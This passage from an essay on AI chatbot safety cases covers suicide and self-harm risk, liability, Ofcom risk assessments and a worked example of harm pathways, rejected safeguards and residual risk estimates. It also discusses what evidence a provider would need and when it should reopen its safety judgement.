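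Companies' actions so far give some support to both sides. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after Adam Raine's parents sued, which suggests that lawsuits can prompt new safeguards. Character.AI, also facing lawsuits, stopped letting minors chat freely with its characters, which is the kind of withdrawal Miers and Yeh predict, although it was probably the right decision for those characters. Nobody appears to have compared what happens to suicidal users under heavier and lighter liability.

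The most convincing part of the objection is that an honest internal record may be used against the company that kept it. Lawmakers could deal with this without granting a general shield, which would also protect companies that had done nothing. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule could stop courts from using a provider's report of a near miss as proof of guilt, but leave the provider liable if it failed to correct the fault.

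### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper says engineers should begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep the case up to date until they retire the system.

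AI developers have borrowed the idea, but Feakins and colleagues think these developers rely too heavily on tests of the finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not only because the test flights went well. Much of the AI work also covers only catastrophes. One influential framework sets its threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so it could miss a chatbot that contributed to suicides one at a time.

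A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms what its writers already believed. In 2006 a fire destroyed an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users and no proven deaths could easily make the same assumption.

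Social media companies seem to have done something similar in their assessments under the Online Safety Act. According to the Molly Rose Foundation's briefing *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), which is based on Ofcom's analysis, none of the 34 assessments of suicide and self-harm content rated the risk as high, and most rated it as low. Only one of 69 assessments of illegal content rated the risk of suicide offences as high. Yet the charity cites research in which more than a third of teenagers had seen suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content on six of the largest sites within a week.

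It is hard to believe that all of those platforms were below the highest category, though some may be low-risk and the charity campaigns for stricter regulation. Ofcom asked 11 platforms to revisit their assessments and five to reconsider their ratings. A provider's own rating of "low" should therefore count for very little, and a safety case should give numbers that somebody else can check.

### An outline for the example provider

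Suppose the example provider runs a general assistant with memory, a version for teenagers and no companion characters. Its main claim might be: "For adults and teenagers who use text chat in English, this version's contribution to suicide and self-harm is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable." The provider has to support "tolerable" and "as low as reasonably practicable" separately, because it could adopt every practicable safeguard and still leave users in too much danger.

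The claim doesn't cover voice conversations or other languages, so the provider should not offer them until it has tested them. The provider can't exclude emotional support from the claim by saying the chatbot is meant for homework and recipes, because it knows people will use the chatbot for emotional support anyway.

The next part matches each harm pathway with safeguards and evidence.

| Harm pathway | Safeguards adopted | Main evidence | Known gap |
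|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information | Trained refusals and a safety system prompt | Outsiders' attempts to get round the refusals | New ways of asking |
| Encouragement | Training, and a move to a safer model when a long conversation turns dangerous | Simulated conversations of at least 50 turns | Real users may behave differently |
| Missed disclosure | Detection, signposting and a £3 million team of human responders | A hand-checked sample of logs | Users who give no hint |
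| Discouraging human contact | Training, trusted contacts, parental alerts, and asking what puts users off seeking help | Contacts that reach a crisis line | Few people may sign up for alerts |
| Dependence | Training, break reminders and teenage settings | User surveys over several months | Cause and effect are hard to separate |
| Mania or delusions | Training and the safer model | Simulated conversations reviewed by psychiatrists | Early signs are easy to miss |

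The provider must then answer HSE's second question for everything it left out. Its reasons will be more useful if it also records what would change each decision.

| Safeguard rejected | Reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding the responder team for another £9 million | Costs 22.5 times the benefit on the middle estimate | A lower cost or a higher estimate of the risk |
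| Direct transfer to a crisis line | The lines the provider asked have no spare capacity | A line offers places in return for funding |
| Identity checks for every user | They intrude on everyone, and adults get the main protections too | Many minors come to harm on adult settings |
| Ending conversations about suicide | It may abandon people in a crisis | A trial in which it works better than the safer model |
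| Routine calls to emergency services | Too many false alarms | Much more accurate detection |

The last step is to estimate the residual risk. Suppose the adopted safeguards prevent two-thirds of the extra deaths, which is a guess. The individual risks below are for someone who stays in the exposed group of 15,000 all year.

| Estimate | Extra deaths a year before | Extra deaths a year after | Individual risk after |
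|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Average of the three | 5.55 | 1.85 | 1 in 8,100 |
| High | 15 | 5 | 1 in 3,000 |

The provider can't yet show that the risk is tolerable. The middle estimate is well below the limit of 1 in 10,000 that HSE suggested for the public, but the average is slightly above it and the high estimate is more than three times it. Cost can't justify a risk above the limit, so a provider that works from the average can no longer reject the larger responder team because of the 22.5 ratio. If expanding the team prevented another fifth of the remaining deaths, the average risk would fall to about 1 in 10,100, just inside the limit.

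The provider could instead look for evidence that the high estimate is wrong, but it has an interest in finding some. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that fixing a limit in advance helps to prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but may also encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. It considers regulators the most legitimate people to set such limits. The example provider's limit comes from HSE, which is an advantage, but someone outside the company should check the estimate the provider compares with it.

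### Which evidence would be enough

Internal test scores are enough to choose between two versions of a model. To get from a good score to a safe chatbot, the provider has to show several other things:

1. The test conversations resemble those of real users at risk.
2. The automated grader agrees with clinicians about which replies are dangerous.
3. The remaining failures are not the most dangerous ones.
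4. Users get the same model, system prompt and detection software that the provider tested.

A chatbot can pass every test and still fail many users. If a provider runs 1,000 independent test conversations and finds no dangerous replies, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If the 15,000 at-risk users each had one conversation a week, they would have 780,000 a year, and a 0.3% rate would mean dangerous replies in up to 2,340 of them. With 30,000 clean tests, that upper limit would fall to 78. Simulated conversations are cheap, so the provider would struggle to justify stopping at 1,000.

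An outside audit can reveal failures that the provider's own tests missed. Common Sense Media's testers found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably recommend a hotline or a professional in conversations about suicide and self-harm, despite OpenAI's efforts to give it stronger safeguards. Auditors should test the finished app without warning the provider and choose their own scenarios. They usually can't see the provider's chat logs, so even a good audit doesn't show how the chatbot responds to real users.

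Incident records can fill that gap if the provider knows what share of incidents they miss. Suppose its software logged 300 dangerous replies in a year. Reviewers check a random sample of conversations by hand and find 40 dangerous replies, 10 of which the software had logged. The software is catching about a quarter, so the true total is probably around 1,200. A record of no deaths would not be reassuring, because the exposed group would have about 75 deaths a year even with a harmless chatbot. A provider that knows of none is not hearing about them.

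Only outcome studies can test directly whether the risk is tolerable. The limit of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a 2% rise in the exposed group's death rate. To distinguish that rise from chance, researchers would need a group in which about 10,000 deaths were expected, because chance alone would move the total by about 100 and a 2% rise would add 200. The example provider would need more than 130 years of data. OpenAI, with about 6,000 expected deaths a year in its exposed group, would need about 20 months. These estimates are best cases because they assume researchers know exactly how many deaths to expect.

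An assessor could reasonably accept that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable if the provider has a recent outside audit, incident records with a known rate of missed incidents, and a convincing reason for rejecting each safeguard it didn't adopt. That evidence would not show that the risk is tolerable. Until providers pool their data for an outcome study, a small provider should say openly that it doesn't know whether its risk is tolerable.

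Someone must also be responsible for the document. In safety engineering, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Two-thirds of the platforms Ofcom examined had not named anyone to make sure their assessments were robust. The example provider should name a senior executive with the power to delay a launch. It should also give the full case to independent reviewers, including clinicians and people who have been suicidal, and publish a summary.

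### What should reopen the judgement

The provider should reopen the case before it launches a new model or changes the system prompt, the memory or the age settings. For a small change, it need only rerun the tests for any pathway the change could affect. Before testing, it should write down which results would stop the launch, so that nobody can move the limit after seeing the scores.

After a death that may be connected with the chatbot, the provider should preserve the conversation and search its logs for the same fault. It should do the same after a near miss, such as a reply that encouraged a suicidal user who then came to no known harm. Near misses are much more common than deaths, so they will usually reveal a fault sooner. If the provider finds a pattern, it should put a temporary fix in place within days, even if finding the cause takes months. If it finds no pattern, the safety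 case may still be sound.

A provider that was justified in rejecting a safeguard can be in breach if it still doesn't adopt it after the price falls. If better software cut the cost of expanding the responder team from £9 million to £3 million, the ratio of cost to benefit on the middle estimate would fall from 22.5 to 7.5. With a disproportion factor of 10, the provider would then have to expand the team. Under the EU's Directive, by contrast, a product isn't defective just because a better one becomes available.

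New evidence can change the judgement in either direction. If a study linked long conversations to suicide attempts, the provider would need stricter limits, while a study that ruled out the high estimate might let it keep the smaller team. The provider should also schedule a full review, perhaps every six months, because dependence among its users might rise slowly without ever causing a single event that anyone would notice.
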